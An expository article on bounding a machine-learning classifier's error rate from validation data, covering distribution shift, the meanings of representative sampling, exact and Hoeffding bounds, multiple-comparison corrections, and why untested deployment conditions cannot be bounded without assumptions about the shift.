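# Bounding a classifier's error in untested deployment conditions from validation on representative cases

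## The error of a classifier and the conditions it meets

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph or a message, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers now come from machine learning: a program adjusts the rule until it fits a collection of examples whose correct classes, or labels, people already know. Those examples are the training data. Before relying on the result, developers usually run it on further labelled cases, the validation set, which they have kept out of training and out of the choice between rival versions, and they count the mistakes. (Machine-learning papers often call these cases a test set and keep "validation" for the cases that developers consult while tuning, which matters when reading their tables.)

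In deployment, a classifier receives kinds of cases that its validation set does not contain, such as images from a hospital's new scanner or from cameras that a wildlife survey puts up in another valley. The problem is how much we can infer from the validation result about the classifier's error on these cases.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the true error of a classifier $c$ as the probability that it gives the wrong label to a case drawn at random from a distribution $D$:

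$$\mathrm{err}_D(c)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(c(x)\neq y\big)$$

A distribution $D$ describes how often each input $x$ occurs with each label $y$. Because $D$ is unknown, we can't observe the true error and can only count errors in a finite sample. The error has the subscript $D$ because the same classifier can have different error rates on different distributions.

When a classifier is used to detect something, such as a tumour, it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm on healthy tissue, and a false negative is a missed tumour. Sensitivity is the share of tumours that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it passes as healthy. A classifier can have a low overall error rate and still have poor sensitivity if positive cases are rare. In the breast-screening data used in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in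 medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023), about 2% of the images are positive, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of about 2% and miss every cancer.

The labelled cases come from a source distribution, and the cases met in deployment come from a target distribution. The two usually differ, and the differences tend to follow recognisable circumstances, such as a hospital, a camera site, a type of computing job or a source of text. Each such circumstance is a condition. A condition is tested if the validation set contains cases from it and untested otherwise, regardless of what the training data contain.

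### Three situations

A condition may appear in both the training data and the validation set, in the validation set alone, or in neither. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports a well-known experiment that comes close to showing all three cases. The researchers trained neural networks to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue, using 302,436 patches from three Dutch hospitals. The networks misclassified 6.8% of other patches from those hospitals. They misclassified 15.1% of patches from a fourth hospital, which the researchers used to choose settings but not for training, and 29.7% of patches from a fifth, which they used for neither.

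The typical drop is probably smaller than this one. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they stopped each training run where accuracy at the fourth hospital peaked, which inflates the 84.9%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Still, harder tissue does not explain the drop. When they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

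An error rate depends on both the classifier and the condition, so the 30% error rate is not a property of the fifth hospital alone. Roschewitz and colleagues trained a different network on data from the same three hospitals and tested it on the fifth. The sensitivity and specificity they report there correspond to about 93% accuracy, or an error rate of about 7%. One network's error rate at a new hospital is therefore little guide to how another network will perform there.

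The fourth and fifth hospitals are both out-of-distribution (OOD) for these networks, meaning that their cases come from a different distribution than a named reference set, in this case the training data. It would be natural to conclude that both lie beyond the reach of statistics. They don't. Langford's central result, the test set bound, holds for every distribution and every classifier, however its makers arrived at it. It requires that the validation cases be independent random draws from the distribution in question, and that nobody used them to pick the classifier. The training data appear nowhere in it. Someone who took a fresh random sample of labelled cases from the fourth hospital could bound the error at the fourth hospital, even for a network that had learned from nothing but holiday photographs. (The published 84.9% does not qualify as it stands, because the researchers used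 those patches for tuning, and because tens of thousands of patches cut from ten slides are far from independent.)

A classifier's error can therefore be bounded in a condition it never trained on, provided labelled cases from that condition are available. The hard case is a condition absent from both the training and validation sets. Good results elsewhere carry over to it only if something links it to the conditions already observed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, similarly argues that low error on the training domains implies low error on a new one only if some relation holds between them, and that theory should state that relation explicitly.

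A condition that appears in the training data but not in the validation set also counts as untested. Training fitted the classifier to the training cases, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

### How the target can differ from the source

The mildest change is a new mix of known conditions. Koh and colleagues write the overall distribution as a weighted sum, $P=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution within condition $d$ and $q_d$ is its share of the cases. Only the shares change. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of cases at one hospital and 9% at another. With equal shares, its error rate is 5%. If 90% of deployment cases come from the second hospital, the rate rises to 8.2%, even though the rate at each hospital is the same. Anyone who knows the separate rates and the new shares can compute the new overall rate. Similarly, in label shift,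 which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists alongside this change, the proportions of the classes change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model may never have learned what pedestrians look like there. The categories overlap somewhat, since a change in the mix of hospitals is also a covariate shift if all the hospitals label alike.

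The labelling rule itself can also change, which researchers call concept shift. For example, if a clinic lowers the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, patients between the new and old thresholds change class even though their readings stay the same. A classifier that was right about them is now wrong, and inspecting the readings alone will not reveal the error. In the extreme case, swapping the two labels of a two-class task leaves every input unchanged but makes a perfect classifier always wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with concept shift inevitably requires further learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

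The last kind of change is the appearance of a class the classifier was not trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Both possible answers are wrong, so the error rate on airplanes is 100% unless the classifier can decline to answer or a separate detector rejects the picture first.

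The term "OOD" alone can refer to any of these changes. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, most work on detecting OOD inputs uses the term to mean new classes, while some also covers covariate shift. Even experts can mistake one for the other. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that other researchers had used receipts as examples of documents outside the collection's categories, although its "budget" category contains receipts. The collection's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so the researchers had little way of knowing this.

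The reference set also needs to be specified. Hodge and colleagues distinguish what a model has learned from its operational design domain, the circumstances in which its makers claim the system is safe. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be just as unfamiliar to a network trained on only a handful of images of it.

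### Bounds, estimates and ranking measures

An estimate is a best guess at the error rate. A bound is a number that the error stays below with stated confidence, given stated assumptions. For a bound $b(S)$ calculated from a random sample $S$, a confidence of $1-\delta$ means

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathrm{err}_D(c)\le b(S)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over which sample is drawn. In Langford's example, a rule that predicts "no rain" every day is wrong on 38 days out of 100, so its estimated error rate is 38%. An exact calculation puts the true rate between 30% and 47% with 90% confidence. That range can still be wrong. If the true rate were 50%, about one sample in a hundred would show 38 errors or fewer, and the range calculated from that sample would not include the true rate.

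People often report a standard deviation with an estimate to help show how imprecise it is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calculates that a standard deviation of one percentage point requires roughly 2,500 cases when the error rate is near 50%, and that halving that deviation requires four times as many. The standard deviation measures variation around the error rate of the distribution that supplied the cases, so a larger sample from the same ten hospitals gives no information about the error rate at an eleventh.

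A benchmark score is an even narrower measure, the share of correct answers on one fixed list of questions. *New Report* (2026), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarises its statistical guide, distinguishes this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because the listed questions are only a sample of that population. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Of the two measures, generalized accuracy resembles an error rate on a distribution, but it covers only questions like those on the list.

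Papers often report AUROC, which can be mistaken for an accuracy. Many classifiers give each case a score and label the case positive if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positive cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC isn't calculated at any particular threshold, so it cannot be the error rate of a system that uses one.

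Mammography shows the gap between the two clearly. Roschewitz and colleagues set a threshold on images from one make of scanner and kept it for three others. The ranking held up well on the new scanners, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity shifted. On one of them, an Italian-branded machine in Hungary, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. When they adjusted the scores so that their distribution matched the one from the original scanner, the index rose to 0.651. This adjustment keeps cases in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC essentially unchanged, and nearly all the loss must have come from the threshold. On the other two scanners, the index stayed at about 0.6 after the adjustment.

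*Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* (2023) found a similar problem when all the scanners came from a single manufacturer. Thresholds that gave at least 90% sensitivity in one set of patients gave 74% to 97% in the others. Even if the system ranks patients well, it misses any cancer that scores below the threshold.

### What a complete claim names

A statement such as "the classifier is 99% accurate" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it. A usable claim names the population of cases it covers, the measure of error, the confidence level and the assumptions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, gives the reason when discussing language models: a precise definition of what an evaluation measures, including its scope and exclusions, limits the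 claims the results can support.

Which conditions look harder for a classifier can depend on both the mix of cases and the measure of error. In another part of *WILDS*, networks identified animals in photographs from cameras that had supplied no training images. Accuracy was higher on a group of 48 cameras than on another group of 32 (71.6% against 62.7%), but macro F1, which gives every species equal weight however rare it is, was lower (31.0 against 37.4). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the groups' different proportions of species and of empty frames. Someone who cares about rare animals and someone who wants to discard empty frames would draw opposite conclusions about which group is harder.

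The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. A classifier made 10 errors in validation on 1,000 labelled cases, 100 from each of ten conditions. Its developers chose these conditions as representative, a word with several meanings. The conditions could be hospitals or sources of text, and the training data may have included all ten or none. In deployment, 10% of cases come from other conditions.

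The estimated error rate is 1%. A complete claim based on this estimate would be that, with 95% confidence, the classifier mislabels less than a share $b$ of cases from an equal mix of these ten conditions, provided that the 100 cases from each condition were drawn from it independently and at random, are correctly labeled, and were not used to choose the classifier. The data determine $b$, but they cannot extend the claim beyond these ten conditions. Of every 10,000 deployed cases, 9,000 come from these conditions and would produce about 90 mistakes at a 1% error rate. The validation set contains no cases from the conditions that produce the other 1,000, so it provides no estimate of their error rate.

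## Choosing representative cases and calculating the bound they support

The developers in the running example describe their ten conditions as representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers in 1979 and 1980 on what people mean by that word, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies Kruskal and Mosteller's list of meanings to machine learning. What the validation cases can show about error depends on which meaning is used, and some meanings support no conclusion at all.

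### What "representative" can mean

Some papers assert that their data are representative without supporting the claim. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found such assertions in 10 of the 108 papers that introduced datasets in one track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They quote a claim in the documentation of a question-answering dataset that a sample of Wikipedia passages is representative of all possible time-sensitive information. The claim comes with no defined population and no method of sampling from one, so we can't calculate a bound from it.

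"Representative" can also mean typical, as with the case nearest the centre of a cluster. If a radiologist picks 100 textbook tumours from each hospital, the sample leaves out faint and half-hidden tumours, on which a classifier probably makes more mistakes. The classifier's error rate on textbook tumours doesn't estimate or bound its error rate at each hospital, however many textbook tumours the radiologist picks.

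A miniature is a sample with the same proportions as the population. Anders Kiær, a Norwegian statistician, proposed such samples in 1895 and used census figures to choose districts that matched the country's industries and geography. But a match on known traits does not guarantee a match on others. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which someone estimates the average length of people's right arms from those whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are closely related. In validation, the unknown trait is whether the classifier gets a case wrong. A sample that matches deployment on hospital, age and sex gives a good estimate of the error rate only if, among patients of the same hospital, age and sex, the sampled ones are no easier to classify than the rest.

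Random selection removes the need for that assumption. Kruskal and Mosteller call this sense of "representative" the absence of selective forces, meaning that chance alone decides which cases enter the sample. It is the only one of the senses that supports a bound for a whole population. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that only a random sample lets us reason from the traits we have checked to those we can't check. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman cited the failure of a large survey that had relied on matching, and argued for dividing a population into groups and drawing at random within each. The chance of selection may differ from group to group if the designers know it and can correct for it with weights.

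However, such a bound covers only the average error. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia. About 5% of its images show darker skin, which may well reflect the population they came from. On 167 images from Bogotá, all five classifiers had lower precision and recall for malignant lesions on darker skin than on lighter skin. The test set is small and the patients come from another country, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a gap like this could easily go unnoticed in a proportional validation set. Among 1,000 cases, only 50 would show darker skin, and a classifier that got ten of those wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 20% on darker skin but only 1% overall.

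Coverage means including cases from every relevant group, whatever its share of the population. It was the most common of the five meanings of "representative" in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's survey, appearing in 66 of the 108 NeurIPS papers and 27 of the 32 papers from ICCV, a computer-vision conference. For example, a coverage sample might contain 100 cases from each of ten conditions. If the developers drew the cases at random within each condition, they can calculate a separate bound for each one. To calculate a bound for the whole population, they also need to know the proportions in which the conditions occur.

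A sample can rarely be a miniature of the population and also cover rare groups well. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard show this with models that predict income from Californian census records. They trained one model on a sample with California's own mix of age, sex and race, and another on a sample that favoured unusual people. The first model had a lower mean squared error in California (0.79 against 0.83), but the second predicted better in 41 of the 50 other places they tried (the remaining states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. They used these samples for training, so the result does not bear directly on validation, but it shows that "representative" can describe two quite different selections from the same records.

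Kruskal and Mosteller advised using "representative" only as a loose label and then specifying exactly how the sampling worked. Anyone judging a bound needs that specification more than the label.

### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose each validation case is an independent random draw from one distribution, on which the classifier's true error rate is $p$. The number of errors $X$ among $m$ cases then behaves like the number of heads in $m$ flips of a biased coin. The probability of $k$ errors or fewer is

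$$\Pr(X\le k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{m-j}$$

With 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a true error rate of 1.5% is plausible, since a classifier with that rate would make ten errors or fewer in about 12% of samples. A true rate of 2% is much less plausible, because only about 1% of samples would then have so few errors. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the true error rate $p$ at which the probability of ten errors or fewer falls to $\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 5% and the bound is about 1.7%.

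The proof in Langford's tutorial is that, whatever the true error rate, the error count falls in the lowest 5% of its distribution in at most 5% of samples, and the bound is too low only in those samples.

The running example departs slightly from the coin-flip model, because its developers took exactly 100 cases from each of the ten conditions instead of drawing 1,000 from a mixture. If the conditions have different error rates, fixing the number of cases from each makes the total number of errors vary less than the model assumes. The 1.7% is therefore still a valid bound for an equal mix of the ten conditions, though slightly higher than necessary.

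A common shortcut is to treat the error count as if it followed a bell curve and add a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to the observed rate. Here this gives 1.5%, which is too low. The shortcut fails when there are no errors, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero and so is the bound, as if the classifier were certain to be perfect. Langford recommends the exact calculation instead, which any statistics package can do.

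Hoeffding's inequality leads to a simpler formula:

$$b=\frac{k}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

In the running example it gives 1% plus a margin of 3.9 percentage points, or 4.9%. The margin is so wide because it has to be adequate for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most. Langford also gives a formula that takes the observed error rate into account,

$$b=\frac{k}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{2(k/m)\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

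which comes to 2.4% here. All three bounds are valid, so someone who reports 4.9% has made no mistake but has thrown away much of what the data show.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any average of independent scores between 0 and 1, including marks with partial credit, which the exact binomial calculation cannot handle. It also lets developers calculate the margin before they collect any cases. A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 cases.

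When a classifier makes no errors on $m$ cases, the exact bound $b$ is the solution of $(1-b)^m=\delta$, which is slightly below $\ln(1/\delta)/m$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about $3/m$, which is known as the "rule of three". A perfect result on 1,000 cases bounds the error rate at 0.3%, and one on 100 cases bounds it at 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995.

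### Where the errors fall

The 1.7% is the same whether every condition produced one error or a single condition produced all ten. To someone who will use the classifier in one of those conditions, the difference is large. The exact bounds for a single condition with 100 cases are:

| Errors in 100 cases | 95% bound for this condition alone | Bound when all ten must hold together with 95% confidence |
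|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 20.2% |

The middle column suits a hospital that decided, before seeing any results, to look only at its own row. Someone who scans all ten conditions and then quotes the bound for the worst one should not rely on that column, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can reach 40%.

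The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% equally among the ten conditions. Each bound then has 99.5% confidence, and all ten hold together with at least 95% confidence. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, applies the same correction when comparing two ways of ordering tests on four models. It reports intervals with 98.75% confidence, which allows each comparison a quarter of the 5%. In the running example, if the developers single out a condition because it produced all ten errors, the appropriate bound is 20% instead of 16%.

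Separate rates also allow a correction for the deployment mix, as with the two hospitals earlier. The estimate is $\sum_d w_d\hat e_d$, where $w_d$ is condition $d$'s share of deployed cases and $\hat e_d$ is the error rate observed there. Suppose all ten errors fell in one condition, which supplies 40% of the deployed cases from tested conditions. The estimated error rate for these cases is then 4%, four times the figure from validation.

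The simplest bound for this mix is a weighted average of the bounds in the last column, $0.4\times20.2\%+0.6\times5.2\%$, or about 11%. Because the ten bounds hold together, this calculation works for any mix, including one that nobody knows until after deployment. If the developers know the shares before they look at the errors, a version of Hoeffding's inequality does better:

$$b=\sum_d w_d\hat e_d+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_d\frac{w_d^2}{m_d}}$$

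where $m_d$ is the number of validation cases from condition $d$. This gives 4% plus 5.5 points, or 9.5%. The uneven weights have a cost: the margin is as wide as it would be for only 500 cases in equal proportions. For features that vary continuously, such as brightness, the weights become ratios of probability densities, which are much harder to find out.

If nobody knows the mix of these conditions in deployment, the largest of the ten corrected bounds holds for any mix. That bound is 20% if one condition produced all the errors, and 7.2% if each condition produced one error.

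An unweighted average implicitly weights each kind of question by how often it appears in the test set. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated how hard each question is for language models in 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, difficulty was spread so unevenly that the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the difficulty scale, on average, to even it out. Sun and colleagues point out that an even spread is only a default for when the intended use is unknown. An application with mostly easy questions would need different weights. A benchmark can rank two models in the wrong order for a given use if the models differ mainly on questions that it over- or under-represents.

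### The number of conditions

The bounds so far concern ten fixed conditions. Now suppose the developers want to learn about all the hospitals in a country and drew their ten at random from a list of them. A hospital passes if the classifier makes at most one error on 100 random cases from it, and all ten pass.

For this purpose the sample size is ten, because the developers drew ten hospitals independently, and none failed. The formula for zero errors gives $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%, so with 95% confidence, at most 26% of the country's hospitals would fail the same test. If one of the ten had failed, the bound would be 39%. Testing more cases in the same hospitals would measure the classifier's performance at each one more precisely but would leave the bound unchanged. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 randomly drawn hospitals with no failures, just as it takes 299 cases without an error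 to bound an error rate at 1%.

A hospital can pass by luck, but this changes the result very little. A hospital with a true error rate above 4.7% has less than a 5% chance of passing. When we allow for this, the ten passes show with 95% confidence that at most 27% of hospitals have an error rate above 4.7%. However, the hospitals above that rate might treat more than 27% of the patients. To bound the share of patients, the developers would have to draw hospitals with probability proportional to their number of patients.

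The precision of an estimate of the average error rate across the country also depends heavily on the number of hospitals sampled. Suppose that the true rates of individual hospitals average 1%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An estimate from ten random hospitals with 100 cases each then has a standard deviation of 0.70 points, the same as an estimate from 200 patients drawn at random from the whole country. Increasing the sample to 1,000 cases from each of the ten hospitals reduces the standard deviation only to 0.64 points, while spreading the original 1,000 cases over 20 hospitals reduces it to 0.54. The binomial bound of 1.7% leaves out the variation between hospitals, so it is not a bound on the average error rate across the country.

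This reasoning doesn't apply to hospitals that the developers picked by hand. The 26% depends on the chance that a random draw includes a bad hospital, and nobody knows the chance that a hand-picked ten includes one. Hospitals that agree to share data may have newer scanners or better records than the rest, so bad hospitals could be common and still never appear among the ten. The developers in the running example chose their conditions, so not even the 26% applies to their validation.

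If developers have a list of conditions, they can use Neyman's method as a compromise. They use their knowledge to divide the list into groups, such as large and small hospitals, and then draw at random within each group. For many classifiers no such list exists, so developers can't sample this way. For example, nobody can list every source of text that a spam filter will process next year.

### Duplicates, reuse and wrong labels

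All these calculations assume the cases are independent, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. Near-duplicate cases are the most common violation. Suppose the 1,000 validation cases are video frames, ten from each of 100 videos, and the classifier gets all ten frames of one video wrong and every other frame right. That amounts to one failure in 100 independent draws, so the bound is 4.7% rather than the 1.7% calculated by treating every frame as independent.

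Duplicates can also arise by accident. Wan and Wang altered images and questions automatically and gave each model 661,500 inputs, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because a random edit sometimes left a short question unchanged. They counted identical inputs only once when measuring how many failing questions each set of tests found. To calculate uncertainty, they resampled whole images, each with all its questions. A good general rule is to count the largest units within which cases resemble each other, such as patients or videos.

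A near-duplicate of a training case does a different kind of damage, because the classifier may simply have memorised the answer.

Using the validation cases to pick the classifier also undermines the bound. If developers test ten versions on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best, its low error count may be partly luck. A Bonferroni correction is enough if all ten versions existed before the test. If the best version made 10 errors, the correction raises the bound from 1.7% to 2.1%. The correction doesn't work when developers study the errors, alter the classifier and test again, because the cases have then influenced which versions exist, and there is no fixed number of versions to correct for. The simplest solution is to keep a fresh set of cases for the final test.

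Finally, the bound applies to disagreement with the labels, which differs from error if some labels are wrong. In the study by Wan and Wang, another language model graded most of the answers. Wan and Wang rechecked 71 answers that had counted as failures, including some of the most fragile, and judged 57 to be real failures after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. An error count can therefore be too high. It can also be too low, because a classifier that learned from the same annotators who labelled the validation set may repeat their mistakes, and these shared mistakes count as correct answers. Many teams recheck only the apparent errors, which can remove false alarms but cannot find shared mistakes.

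If at most a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, the true error rate is at most the bound on disagreement plus $\eta$. The team also has to bound $\eta$. If it rechecks 300 random labels and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. The bound for the running example would then be 2.7%, with 90% confidence because it relies on two statements that each have 95% confidence. When error rates are this low, label quality can matter as much as the number of cases.

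### Choosing conditions by combining factors

Developers who have to choose conditions by hand can do so systematically with combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. They first list the factors that might matter and a few possible values for each. For a wildlife classifier, the factors might be season, time of day, habitat, weather and make of camera. With four values each, these five factors have 1,024 combinations, too many for most teams to test. But 16 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values, such as snow with a given camera, at least once. Testers cover pairs because, in their experience with software, interactions between a small number of components cause nearly all failures.

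Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal U^t|}$$

where $\mathcal U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of values for $t$ factors at a time, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in $D$. The 16 wildlife conditions have 100% coverage for pairs ($t=2$). For triples, they include 160 of 640 combinations, or 25%.

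A high figure still leaves most of the larger combinations untested. Each pair appears in only one of the 16 conditions, and a bound for that condition does not extend to the other 63 combinations that contain the same pair. Continuous factors such as brightness must first be divided into bins, and images within one bin may differ in ways that affect the classifier. The calculation also leaves out any factor that nobody listed.

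How much the list matters is clear from an experiment that Cody and colleagues ran on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They described every image by four factors: the digit itself, whether it contains a loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map produced by a second network. An image counted as covered if all six of its pairs of values occurred among the upright images. (Coverage here is relative to the training data, but the same calculation works for a validation set.)

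Coverage helped to pick out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of covered images correctly, compared with 18% of uncovered ones. But the network was not reliable on covered images. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images still counted as covered, and the network classified only 21% of those correctly. When Cody and colleagues left out the position on the map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation hardly affects the other three factors.

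They present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no correlation between coverage and error on natural inputs, but their evidence is mixed. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell. But someone preparing for deployment would more naturally measure the reverse, the share of pairs in the new images that is missing from the old ones. That share was 7% at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95%, and 9% at 90 degrees, where accuracy was 17%.

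Wan and Wang test choosing cases by pairs more directly, because they ran every combination and could check what a smaller selection would have missed. They damaged each image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and altered each question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, giving 400 joint combinations per question. Two of the four models they tested were versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family. Of the questions these two models answered correctly under every image change alone and every text change alone, they got between 26% and 29% wrong under at least one joint combination. These failures would barely show up in average accuracy, because fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers to those questions were wrong.

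Twenty-five combinations are enough to include every pair of values in this design. On average, testing such a selection found only 53% of the vulnerable questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest changes found more (65% and 68%), and testing in an order based on other models' past failures found about 80%. Developers who want to discover faults should probably start from known failures and use pairs to check for gaps. They still need a separate random sample from each condition to calculate a bound, because the failure rate on cases selected for difficulty does not estimate the error rate in deployment.

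## Why the bound does not reach untested conditions without an assumption

In the running example, 10 errors in 1,000 cases gave a 95% bound of 1.7% for an equal mix of the ten tested conditions. One in ten deployed cases comes from an untested condition, and changing the formula cannot extend the bound to those cases.

### Two worlds with the same validation result

Two worlds could be identical except for the correct labels of the inputs from untested conditions, $U$. The classifier's labels for these inputs are all correct in the first world and all wrong in the second. The validation set contains no cases from $U$, so the developers would see the same cases, labels and ten errors in either world. Any method of computing a bound from validation results would therefore give the same bound in both. Since the classifier's error on $U$ is 100% in the second world, a bound on that error must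 be 100% to be valid in both.

For the whole deployment, let $u$ be the share of cases that fall in $U$ and let $b$ be the bound for the tested conditions. The best bound without a further assumption is

$$(1-u)\,b+u$$

In the running example, this is 0.9 × 1.7% + 10%, or about 11.5%. This figure assumes that the tested conditions occur equally often in deployment. If their mix is unknown, the corrected bounds for single conditions have to replace the 1.7%, which raises the result to 16.5% if each condition produced one error and to 28% if a single condition produced all ten.

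Almost all of the 11.5% bound comes from the untested share, so more validation in the same ten conditions would barely lower it. Even with no errors, the bound would be 10.3% after 1,000 cases and 10% after a million. To get below 5% with the present results, the developers would have to reduce the untested share to about 3.3%, by testing more conditions or by not using the classifier in some of the untested ones.

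The share of deployed cases that come from untested conditions may also be an estimate. If the developers checked 1,000 randomly drawn deployed cases and found that 100 came from untested conditions, the 95% upper bound on the share is 11.7%. The overall bound then rises to about 13.2%, and its confidence level is 90% because it requires both 95% bounds to hold.

We can construct a world like the second one for any error rate in $U$, including the 30% that Koh and colleagues measured at their fifth hospital. The validation result is the same in all of these worlds, so we can't use it to determine which rates are possible. Classifiers are rarely wrong about everything, but ruling out an error rate of 100% doesn't give us a smaller upper bound unless we also assume which other rates are possible.

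Nearly every individual input from the tested conditions is also missing from the validation set, but we can rule out failure on all of those with high confidence because the validation cases were drawn at random. If the classifier failed on a region containing 10% of the cases from the tested conditions, 1,000 random draws would miss that region with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. The exact bound already allows for failures rare enough to escape the sample, but not for failures in $U$, where cases had no chance of being drawn.

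### Unlabelled inputs do not settle the matter

Deployment usually produces plenty of unlabelled inputs, but we can't use them to determine which world we are in, because the two worlds contain the same inputs and differ only in the labels. A million unlabelled scans from new hospitals would show how common such scans are and what they look like, but the bound would still include the whole untested share.

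Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result. Suppose we know exactly the source distribution, including its labels, and how often each input occurs in the target. We can then work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if an assumption about the shift rules out all but one of the labelling rules the target could have.

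If one rule remains, we can simply compute the error from it. For the other direction, suppose that two rules remain in a two-class problem, and let $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ be the probabilities they give that input $x$ belongs to class 1. Now build a classifier that answers 0 wherever $p(x)$ is larger than $p'(x)$, and 1 wherever it is smaller. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first rule than under the second. The difference between its two error rates is

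$$\int \big|p(x)-p'(x)\big|\;p_t(x)\,dx$$

where $p_t(x)$ describes how often each input occurs in the target. This is above zero if the rules differ on inputs that actually occur. Both rules fit everything we know, so no method can tell which error rate is the true one.

The proof picks the classifier to suit the two rules, so it might not apply to a particular classifier. The two rules could make that classifier wrong on different inputs but equally often, and we would then know its accuracy without knowing the labels. If we make no assumption, the argument applies to every classifier, because we can choose the two rules to suit whichever one is in use.

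An invented medical example shows how much the assumption can matter. A screening test is positive in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients at the first hospital are sick. A classifier that calls a patient sick whenever the test is positive has an error rate of 20% there. At a second hospital, 36% of tests are positive, compared with 60% at the first. Under covariate shift, patients with the same test result are equally likely to be sick at either hospital, and the error rate at the second is 17%. Under label shift, the test is still positive in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which implies that 10% of patients at the second hospital are sick and the error rate is 28%. Both error rates are consistent with the same labelled data from the first hospital and the same unlabelled test results from the second.

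Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because the errors agree if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's threshold lies midway between the curves. Any method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled data, including the one they propose, depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

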